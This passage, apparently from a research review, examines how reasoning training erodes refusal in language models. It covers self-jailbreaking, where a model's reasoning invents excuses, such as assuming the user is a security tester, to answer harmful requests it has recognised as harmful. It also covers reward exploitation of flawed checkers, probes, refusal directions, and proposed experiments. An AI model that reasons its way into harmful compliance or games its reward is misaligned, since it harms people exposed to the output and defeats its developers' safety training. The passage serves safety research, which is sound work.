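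The most detailed measurements in all three studies therefore come from SFT, including distillation (SFT on a stronger model's answers), and there is less evidence from RL. Yong and Bach also found self-jailbreaking in two sets of models that they list as trained to reason by RL alone, UniReason and Nvidia's Nemotron, and in Phi-4-mini-reasoning, which had both SFT and RL. But Nvidia started its Nemotron run from a distilled R1 model, so some of the self-jailbreaking could predate RL. Yin and colleagues classify five model families as RL-trained, and two of these, Phi and Qwen3-Thinking, showed little or no drop in the internal refusal signal at the end of the reasoning. This suggests that RL does not generally cause this drop, although Microsoft in fact trained Phi-4-Reasoning by SFT and used RL only for a later version.

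### Models that argue themselves into complying

Yong and Bach tested models on the 313 harmful requests in StrongREJECT. Fewer than 5% of the answers were harmful before reasoning training, and 60% to 95% were afterwards. In 20% to 60% of the harmful cases, at least one sentence in the reasoning made an excuse for complying. For example, when someone asked how to steal customers' card details from a shop, a model's reasoning included the assumption that the user was a security professional testing defences. In more than 85% of the cases with an excuse, the model had also written that the request was harmful or illegal.

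To see how the excuses affected s1.1-7B internally, they used two directions in its activations. One separates complying from refusing, and the other separates judging a prompt harmful from judging it safe. They measured the activations before and after each sentence in 102 hand-checked cases. An excuse raised the compliance score by 3.1 on average and lowered the perceived-harm score by 2.9. When they had the model rewrite the sentence until it contained no excuse, the changes were only −0.2 and +0.1.

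This is good evidence that the excuses change the model's internal state, but the comparison does not show how often rewriting an excuse would have changed the final answer. A separate test came closer to showing this by artificially raising the perceived-harm signal just after the excuse. Many refusals returned, so a low signal seems to help the model comply.

Other results in the study suggest much of the change happens before the reasoning starts. At the last token of the prompt, s1.1-7B already had a strongly positive compliance score, while the Qwen model it came from had a strongly negative one. Excuses alone are not enough to make a model comply. After Yong and Bach added a few safety examples to the training data, about 37% of the model's safe responses still contained an excuse in the reasoning.

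The losses also occurred without long reasoning. Yong and Bach fixed the reasoning at 500 tokens for every model. In the earlier worked example, where refusal has a 2% chance of failing in each 100 tokens, a model would still refuse about 90% of the time after 500 tokens. Failure rates of 60% to 95% would require a much higher chance of failure per token, or a model that was likely to comply from the start.

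### A drop at the first token

Yang, Yu and colleagues compared each distilled model with an instruction-tuned model from the same family. They built a refusal signal from the instruction-tuned model and measured it in both models at each token on 100 harmful prompts per pair. The two models' signals were fairly close on the prompt tokens. At the first generated token, the gap widened by 189% of the average signal strength in the Llama pair, 20% in the smaller Qwen pair and 100% in the larger one. The distilled models were not trained from these instruction-tuned models, so the gap does not measure how much refusal was lost in training.

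Some of the apparent collapse in the signal may also reflect how reasoning responses ordinarily begin. To build the signal, Yang, Yu and colleagues looked for the parts of the model that most affect whether a response starts with "Sure" or "I" (as in "I'm sorry"). The distilled models start most responses with words like "Okay" or "Alright", even when they go on to refuse. The distilled Llama model, which had the largest drop, also showed a noticeable drop on harmless prompts.

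When Yang, Yu and colleagues forced models to begin their reasoning with the word "Safety", the attack success rate on StrongREJECT fell from 49.2% to 20.1% in the smaller distilled Qwen model and from 37.4% to 4.5% in the distilled Llama model. All eight openings they tried mentioned safety, so the effect could come from the reminder itself rather than from repairing a fault at the first token. A longer reminder also raised the rate at which the models wrongly refused harmless requests, from 13.2% to 38.0% in the Qwen model and from 5.2% to 22.4% in the Llama model.

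GRPO is less likely than distillation to create a fixed opening of this kind. A distilled model imitates the opening of every example, so it quickly learns to start with "Okay" if most examples do. In GRPO, all the answers in a group follow the same prompt. If they all open with "Okay", their advantages add up to zero, so the updates to that word should cancel when the algorithm weights every token equally. RL can still change the opening if some first words lead to correct answers more often than others, or if updates to later tokens affect it through the shared weights. But the onset collapse in distilled models is weak evidence that outcome-rewarded RL would cause one.

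### A drop at the end of the reasoning

Yin and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier, to estimate from a model's activations whether the model will refuse. In poorly aligned models, the probe's refusal score rose, levelled off and then fell sharply at the markers that end the reasoning. They traced the fall to a small set of attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Switching off about 3% of the heads brought the attack success rate below 10%.

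The probe may partly detect harmful subject matter. Its examples of refusals were responses to harmful requests, while its examples of normal answers came from ordinary conversations, so it could separate the two by topic alone. A high score in the middle of the reasoning might then reflect only the harmful topic. Still, switching off the attention heads made the answers safer, which suggests that the final drop in the score matters, because a drop that merely reflected the closing markers would not explain this result.

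Yin and colleagues tested the same distilled 7-billion-parameter Qwen and 8-billion-parameter Llama models as Yang, Yu and colleagues, so their disagreement comes at least partly from how they measured refusal. Both results can also be true, because a model might begin in a compliant style, identify the harm as it reasons, and then give an answer that doesn't reflect it.

Although the drop occurs in the final tokens, it could still depend on the length of the reasoning before them. Yin and colleagues tested this by cutting the reasoning short and forcing the model to answer. The drop became smaller and the model refused more often, which supports the longer-reasoning explanation for distilled models.

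### How early the outcome is settled

In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026), Ri, Panigrahi and Arora tested four reasoning models, including the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 Think model, whose training ended with RL. They trained a probe on each model's activations at the first reasoning token to predict whether the final answer would refuse the request. The probes' AUROC ranged from 0.84 to 0.95. The signal was weak through most of the prompt and rose sharply just before the model began to write.

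They also cut each model's reasoning at several points and sampled eight final responses from each cut. On their scale, an even split between refusal and compliance scores 1, and a 95-to-5 split scores 0.19. The average score was already below 0.2 after a fifth of the reasoning.

This result is hard to reconcile with a constant chance of abandoning refusal. With a 2% chance in each 100 tokens, a 2,000-token response that has not abandoned refusal after 400 tokens would end in refusal about 72% of the time, which gives a score of 0.80. Including the responses that had already abandoned refusal by then lowers the average score to about 0.74, still far above 0.2. The comparison assumes that the models kept reasoning after each cut. It is also somewhat biased against the constant-chance model, because the tests included many prompts with an obvious right response.

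Reasoning could still affect an outcome that is settled early, since a model whose reasoning always led it to comply would also give consistent results. Ri and colleagues therefore compared each model with and without its reasoning, using 32 responses per prompt in each mode. The usual response stayed the same on 70% to 97% of prompts. Where it changed, reasoning made three of the models more likely to comply and GPT-OSS-20B more likely to refuse.

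So whether a model reasons at all, and how it starts, may matter more than how long it reasons. An RL run that lengthens reasoning from 2,000 to 8,000 tokens might then have little effect on refusal unless it also changes how the reasoning starts. The OLMo 3 Think models partly fit this view because they became better at refusing during an RL stage in which their answers averaged more than 10,000 tokens. But their reward also covered general chat, which could have hidden a harmful effect of length. All these tests use finished models, so finding where in an answer refusal changes doesn't show when it changes during training.

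### How researchers calculate the refusal direction

Researchers can measure the refusal direction at any checkpoint without generating a response. They run a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones through the model and record the activations at one layer, at the last token before the response. They then use the difference-in-means method, subtracting the average activation for the harmless prompts from the average for the harmful ones.

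Real activations have thousands of dimensions, but two are enough to show the calculation. If activations average (3, 1) on harmful prompts and (1, 1) on harmless ones, the difference is (2, 0). If that difference has become (1.5, 1) by a later checkpoint, the cosine similarity between the two directions is 0.83, a rotation of 34 degrees. If the later difference were (0.5, 0) instead, the cosine would be 1, even though the two averages were only a quarter as far apart. Because cosine similarity measures rotation but not shrinkage, researchers also need to report the length of the difference.

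The method also separates prompts by whether they are harmful rather than by whether the model refuses them. These groupings are nearly the same in a model that reliably refuses harmful requests, but they can differ after further training. The reasoning models that Yong and Bach tested correctly labelled 95% to 99% of the StrongREJECT requests as unsafe when asked, yet answered most of them. A direction calculated from such a model could look well preserved because the model still identifies harmful requests.

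### Drift during supervised training

Du, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, tracked the refusal direction in Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 models through ten epochs (passes through the data) of SFT on logical reasoning and general conversation. The direction moved steadily away from its starting position in all three and shifted most in the first epoch. The drift was generally greatest in the deeper layers of the Llama models and in the middle layers of Qwen2.

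The first epoch is a tenth of the run, so the early shift could have been sudden or spread over the whole epoch. Cosine similarity also understates how much of the direction's rotation came early, because a fall from 1 to 0.95 takes 18 degrees of rotation but a further fall to 0.90 takes only another 8.

This fast early drift is the opposite of the slow start that Springer and colleagues derived for damage to safety, but the two don't directly conflict, because a direction can rotate before behaviour changes much. Du and colleagues suggest that the drift is fastest early because the training loss is highest then. In an RL run, the model learns from its own answers instead of fitting a set of examples, so the direction need not move fastest at the start.

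To test whether the drift matters, Du and colleagues penalized changes in the projection of each training example's activations onto the starting direction. A mild penalty reduced both the drift and the loss of safety without hurting task performance. A strong penalty protected safety further but reduced task performance. Applying the strongest penalty early in training worked even better.

These results support a causal role for the direction but don't isolate its effect. The penalty applied at every layer and to every token of the target answers, so it may also have limited how much the model changed overall. A control with an equally strong penalty on an unrelated direction would help separate the two effects. The final version of the method also included about 1,000 safety examples, which can strengthen refusal directly.

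### Why the direction can move when refusal does not

*Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* traces the refusal direction partly to the opening words of the refusals in the training data. When most refusals begin with the same word, the training updates for different harmful prompts push the activations in similar ways and produce a concentrated refusal signal. The paper measures this concentration with stable rank, which is roughly the number of directions over which a set of vectors spreads. For the first words of the refusals, stable rank equals 1 divided by the share of the most common word. It is 1.25 if 80% of refusals begin with "I", and 5 if five openings are equally common. In tests on a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, refusals were harder to remove by deleting a single direction when the openings were more varied.

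If the direction partly reflects how refusals begin, a change in wording could rotate it without changing how often the model refuses, just as new wording can make the first-token margin misleading. Conversely, a stable refusal signal does not show that other safety behaviour is intact. In the search agents that Yang, Padarha and colleagues trained, activations moved far along a separate harmful-search direction while refusal scores barely changed.

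### Using an internal signal to date a loss

An internal signal and the refusal margin can both change while the refusal rate has hardly moved. Activations for a fixed prompt also involve no sampling, so comparing them prompt by prompt could reveal very small changes. The internal signal may therefore seem to change first even if refusal began to weaken at the same step. To find out which changed first, researchers should compare the internal signal with the refusal margin on the same prompts, using the same rule to decide when each began to change.

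Researchers also need to choose between keeping the starting model's refusal direction and recalculating it at each checkpoint. Suppose the signal along the original direction falls from 3 to 1. Refusal may have weakened, or the direction may have rotated by about 70 degrees while the signal stayed equally strong. Recalculating the direction would distinguish these cases, but the new direction might measure recognition of harm instead of refusal. Reporting both versions would make this mistake easier to notice.

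A probe's errors, like a judge's, make a real change look smaller. The first-token probes that Ri and colleagues trained had a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on refusals and on compliant answers) of 76% to 88%. If they were equally accurate on both, a 10-point fall in refusal would appear as a fall of only about 5 to 8 points. A probe could also become less accurate as the model changes, which might look like a loss of refusal, so probes need the same checks against full responses as the first-token margin.

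If the internal signal starts to change only after the refusal margin has fallen, that change cannot have caused the initial loss. An earlier change could have caused it, which researchers can test by adding the original direction back to the activations at each checkpoint. If adding the same amount restores refusal at step 200 but has no effect at step 800, the later layers stopped responding to the signal between those steps, even if the direction itself has hardly moved.

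## Testing an explanation with matched training runs

Reward, KL divergence, entropy and reasoning length usually all change during an RL run, so a fall in refusal will coincide with changes in several of them, whatever its cause. Suppose refusal falls in a straight line over 1,000 steps, while entropy falls exponentially to 5% of its starting value. Across 25 evenly spaced checkpoints, the two have a correlation of 0.93, even though we assumed no link between them. Testing more checkpoints would not remove the correlation, because it comes from both curves trending downward.

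A better test is to train the model again with one factor changed and everything else the same. The table shows the results expected under each cause for five such runs, compared with an ordinary run. It omits greater skill, which would not lower the refusal rate in any run.

| Changed factor | Task pressure | Prior drift | Loss of diversity | Longer reasoning | Reward exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
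| Random rewards | No loss | Same loss at equal KL | Loss only if entropy falls | Loss only if reasoning lengthens | No loss |
| Stronger KL penalty | Same loss at equal accuracy | Less loss at equal accuracy | Less loss only if entropy stays higher | Less loss only if reasoning stays shorter | Less loss only if exploits are rarer |
| Entropy held up | Same loss at equal accuracy | Same loss at equal KL | Little or no loss | Same loss at equal length | Same loss at equal exploit rate |
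| Cap on reasoning length | Same loss at equal accuracy | Same loss at equal KL | Same loss at equal entropy | Little or no loss | Same loss at equal exploit rate |
| Loopholes closed | Same loss at equal accuracy | Same loss at equal KL | Same loss at equal entropy | Same loss at equal length | No loss |

### Random rewards

A random-reward run assigns rewards by coin toss instead of using the checker. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, prove that such a reward carries no information about which answers are correct. On average, it also does not favour attempting maths problems over declining them. If the model still becomes less likely to refuse harmful requests, task pressure is not necessary for the loss of refusal.

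The weights keep changing even when coin tosses set the rewards. In a group of eight answers, all eight tosses agree only once in 128 groups on average, so nearly every group has non-zero advantages. But the updates mostly point in unrelated directions. If they were independent and equal in size, 1,000 of them would typically move the weights about as far as 32 steps in one constant direction. Refusal might therefore stay flat only because the model barely changed, so the table compares these runs at equal KL divergence.

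The effect of random rewards depends heavily on the starting model. Mao and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 checkpoints on synthetic arithmetic problems for 500 steps, with eight seeds per checkpoint. Accuracy rose by an average of 4.3 points when training started from the end of the main pretraining stage. It rose by an average of 26.8 points when training started from a slightly later checkpoint, but four of the eight runs produced most of that gain. Across the 12 later checkpoints they tested, the average change ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points.

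If half of all runs jump and half do not, three seeds will all behave the same way a quarter of the time, so a random-reward comparison may need more seeds than the others. Mao and colleagues also left out models that had already been post-trained, which include every model that has learned to refuse, because the earlier training would make the results harder to interpret.

In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) started from a post-trained model, the SFT version of OLMo 3. When they trained it with random rewards on 10,000 varied prompts, its entropy rose sharply near step 400, and its scores on maths, general knowledge and instruction following collapsed together. If a model stopped refusing during such a collapse, we could infer little about ordinary training.

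When training used only 100 maths prompts, the damage was much narrower. By step 400, accuracy on school maths had fallen from 86% to about 32%, but the instruction-following score had fallen only from about 79% to 77%. A model can therefore change a lot on its training prompts and very little elsewhere, which is a problem for the simplest version of prior drift. However, Clay and colleagues did not measure refusal.

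Random rewards can change entropy too. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that entropy in Qwen2.5-Math-7B fell under random rewards with GRPO's usual clipping, which limits changes to token probabilities, and rose without it. Removing clipping is also risky. A distilled Llama model trained without it gained 11 points on a maths test in 100 steps, then deteriorated sharply around step 150 as its gradients exploded. The random-reward run should therefore use the same clipping as the ordinary run, and researchers should log its entropy before they attribute any loss of refusal to drift.

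### A stronger KL penalty

A stronger KL penalty reduces drift, but it also slows learning. *Safety Instincts* (2025), which uses RL to make models safer, reports that the model resisted 99.7% of attacks with a penalty strength of 0.0001 and 93.6% with a strength of 0.01. The stronger penalty held back the improvement in safety. In a maths run, the same slowing could delay a loss of refusal that comes from task pressure, making drift look like the cause.

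The KL penalty can also be too weak to test the explanation. For Qwen3-1.7B, *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025) reports an average maths accuracy of 53.4% with a KL penalty and 54.0% without one. Researchers should confirm that the penalty substantially reduced KL divergence before interpreting the refusal rate.

Applying the penalty only to some prompts can reduce the slowing. *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (2026) applies it only to harmless prompts during safety training, which limits unnecessary refusals. To test prior drift in a maths run, researchers could apply the penalty only to ordinary conversation. Applying it to harmful requests would protect refusal directly, whatever the cause of the loss, so preserved refusal would be little evidence of drift.

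The timing of the penalty matters as well. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) analyses a model that chooses between answering and abstaining, and the same formula applies to a choice between refusing and complying. If the refusal margin starts at v₀ and is now v, the penalty pulls it back with a strength proportional to

p(1 − p) × (v₀ − v),

where p is the current refusal probability. Starting from a margin of 3 (95% refusal), the pull is 0.75 when refusal has fallen to 50%, 0.27 at 5% and only 0.02 at 0.25%. A penalty that starts after refusal has almost disappeared may therefore fail to restore it, even when it applies to harmful prompts. This failure would not show that drift was harmless.

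### Entropy and reasoning length

Changing the clipping limits can raise or lower entropy. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains that the upper limit mostly affects unlikely tokens in correct answers. Raising it lets those tokens gain more probability, which increases entropy. The lower limit mostly affects unlikely tokens in wrong answers, and loosening it lets training suppress them further, which reduces entropy. Researchers could use the two limits to train one model with higher entropy than usual and another with lower entropy. If loss of diversity causes the loss of refusal, refusal should differ between the two models in the direction that the per-prompt refusal rates predict.

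Some popular remedies are less suitable. Hao and colleagues tested two methods that give extra weight to high-entropy tokens, and once entropy had started to decline, both made it fall faster than ordinary GRPO did. Giving less weight to tokens likely to cause large changes in entropy worked better.

Entropy control also changes how fast the model learns. In *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR from a Gradient-Preserving Perspective*, Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026) varied the clipping limits during training. One schedule raised entropy in the first half of the run and lowered it in the second. Reward was lower than with ordinary GRPO early in the run and higher later. Comparing the two runs at the same step, early or late, would therefore mean comparing models of different capability.

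A cap on reasoning length has a different side effect: it adds pressure to answer quickly, because a model that reaches the cap before answering is marked wrong and loses reward. A mild reward for brevity may be less disruptive. In the *Self-Aligned Reward* runs without a KL penalty, the paper's method cut the average answer from 779 to 560 tokens and lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points. These were short answers from a small model, so accuracy could fall further for a model that reasons for 10,000 tokens.

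If entropy or reasoning length did not also differ on harmful requests, the run has not tested the explanation.

### Closing the loopholes

To test whether reward exploitation explains the loss of refusal, researchers repair the checker in one of two training runs and keep the tasks the same. They also need to match the other settings, including the KL penalty. The AI Security Institute's prompted runs did not always match these settings. Exploits inflate the training reward only in the run with the flawed checker, so researchers should compare the runs' scores on hidden tests instead.

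A less drastic option is to vary how many tasks have a loophole. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* trained each model for 300 steps on an even split of exploitable and non-exploitable tasks. It found that safety training could increase or reduce harmful exploitation depending on the environment's design, so a result from one set of tasks may not hold for another.

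### Comparing runs at equal reward

Because most of these changes affect learning, researchers should compare runs at equal reward as well as at the same step. In the invented example below, a stronger KL penalty seems to protect refusal at step 300:

| Run | Step | Accuracy | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 300 | 60% | 80% |
| Stronger penalty | 300 | 45% | 88% |
| Stronger penalty, possible result A | 700 | 60% | 80% |
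| Stronger penalty, possible result B | 700 | 60% | 88% |

In result A, the penalty only delayed the drop in refusal, which was the same size for the same gain in accuracy. In result B, the model learned just as much maths but kept more of its refusal, as prior drift predicts if KL divergence stayed lower.

To find matching checkpoints, researchers can adapt the method that *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) used to find models with equal safety scores. The paper tested every 128 steps to find the right part of the run, then every step within that part, and matched scores separately for each seed. A checkpoint chosen this way may match partly by chance, so researchers should confirm the match on a second set of maths problems. Random-reward runs may never reach the ordinary run's accuracy, so KL divergence is the better basis for matching them.

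### Branching from a saved checkpoint

When two training runs differ from step 0, their models may have diverged in many ways by the time refusal falls. Branching keeps the models identical until shortly before then. Researchers find where refusal starts to fall in an ordinary run, then restart training from a checkpoint just before that point and change one factor.

Suppose refusal begins to fall at step 430, and researchers close the loopholes in one branch from step 400 and another from step 460. There are several possible results:

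- If refusal holds steady in the first branch and stops falling in the second, the loss depends on continued exploitation.
- If refusal holds steady in the first branch but keeps falling in the second, exploitation started a process that no longer needs it.
- If refusal falls in both branches as it did in the original run, exploits after step 400 were not necessary, though earlier ones may have contributed.

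Each altered branch needs to be compared with an unchanged branch from the same checkpoint. Truong (2026), in *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence*, used this method on a tiny model learning modular addition. The two branches in each pair started with the same weights, optimiser state and random seed, and used the same training batches, but one had increased weight decay (a pull on the weights towards zero) for 200 steps. Truong repeated each comparison three times. The effect on test loss 500 steps later was much more consistent across repeats than across checkpoints, but it became less consistent over longer periods.

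RL branches cannot train on exactly the same data, because each model writes its own answers. Several unchanged restarts from step 400 would show how much the timing of refusal's decline varies by chance. If refusal falls near step 430 in all of them, the model at step 400 was already close to losing it. If refusal falls at step 450 in one restart and step 900 in another, a single changed branch is weak evidence about the effect of the change.

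Restarting also requires the optimiser's state as well as the weights. Adam, the optimiser most developers use, keeps two running averages for every parameter. At full precision, these and the weights take about 84 gigabytes for a 7-billion-parameter model, six times as much as a copy used only for testing. Changing the hardware layout can also affect the result. In a small pretraining run, *MoE Pretraining* (2026) found that changing it 84% of the way through left the final model almost unchanged, but changing it at 10% had a large effect. The paper did not test RL, so the safest course is to run both branches on the same set-up.

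Checkpoints also need to be saved often enough that branches meant to start at different stages of training don't start from the same model. *Why Does Train-Validation Separation Emerge?* (2026) started 240 fine-tuning branches from checkpoints chosen by training accuracy. In one setting, the same checkpoint was the first to pass both 87.5% and 93.75%, so the branches for those two stages had the same starting point.

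### The cost of one design

For a maths run with a reliable checker, five kinds of run would cover most of the explanations: an ordinary run, random rewards, a stronger KL penalty, entropy held up and a length cap. With three seeds each, 25 checkpoints per run, 300 harmful prompts and four responses per prompt, the number of answers to grade is

5 × 3 × 25 × 300 × 4 = 450,000.

At 2,000 tokens per answer, the models would write 900 million tokens. A coding experiment would need a sixth kind of run with the loopholes closed, which would add 90,000 answers.

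Much of this work is unnecessary, because all 15 runs start from the same model and a coarse first pass can show where closer testing is needed. Suppose each run lasts 1,000 steps and nine of the 15 show a loss of refusal. A two-stage scheme would then need:

| Test | Answers |
|---|---|
| Starting model, four responses per prompt | 1,200 |
| Every run at steps 200, 400, 600, 800 and 1,000, one response per prompt | 22,500 |
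| Three more responses per prompt at step 1,000 in every run | 13,500 |
| One checkpoint per run matched on accuracy or KL divergence, four responses per prompt | 18,000 |
| Nine checkpoints, 20 steps apart, within the interval where refusal fell, four responses per prompt, in nine runs | 97,200 |
| Total | 152,400 |

This is about a third of the original number, and it locates each loss of refusal to within 20 steps instead of about 42. Even if all 15 runs lost refusal, the total would be 217,200. For models that answer without reasoning, measuring the first-token margin at every saved checkpoint could reveal small losses or brief dips that the first pass misses.

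The scheme requires saving checkpoints more often than many projects do. Some runs in *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) saved them every 50 or 100 steps, and others saved none. Getting intermediate versions of closed models is harder still. Schreiber and Goldstein tried to create them for GPT-4o by fine-tuning on one portion of the data at a time, but small portions produced no measurable change and large ones skipped over the transition.

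The number of seeds limits the conclusions more than the number of graded answers does. If final refusal rates vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 5 points, the 95% interval for the difference between two kinds of run is about ±11 points with three seeds each and ±6 with six. Grading more answers from the same runs would barely narrow this interval, so any savings are better used to run more seeds.

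### Results that would reject each cause

Researchers should set their rules for rejecting an explanation before they see the results. They can use a few runs to find the onset of refusal loss and finalize the measurements, then train new runs with different seeds for the actual test, as Truong did.

Suppose the ordinary runs lose 30 points of refusal, and a main cause is one that accounts for more than half of that loss. Removing it should then save more than 15 points. Researchers can reject the cause if the whole 95% interval for the saving lies below 15. With the intervals above, the measured saving would have to be under about 4 points with three seeds, or about 9 with six. For random rewards, the saving is the difference in refusal from the ordinary runs at equal KL divergence. The rules for each cause are:

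- Reject pressure to complete the task if random rewards save too little refusal, even though non-answers to maths problems remain as common as at the start.
- Reject prior drift if a stronger penalty at least halves KL divergence on ordinary conversation but saves too little refusal at equal accuracy.
- Reject loss of diversity if entropy on harmful prompts never falls below its starting level and the saving is still too small at equal accuracy.
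- Reject longer reasoning if the length cap keeps reasoning on harmful prompts at its original length but saves too little at equal accuracy.
- Reject reward exploitation if a careful search finds no exploits after the loopholes are closed, and the saving is too small at equal hidden-test accuracy.

These rules can fail when either of two causes alone is enough to produce the loss. If longer reasoning and drift could each lower the refusal rate by 30 points, and their effects do not add up, then removing only one would leave the full loss, and applying the rules would wrongly rule out both. When no change made alone reduces the loss, the next run should combine the two most plausible changes, such as a length cap and a stronger KL penalty.
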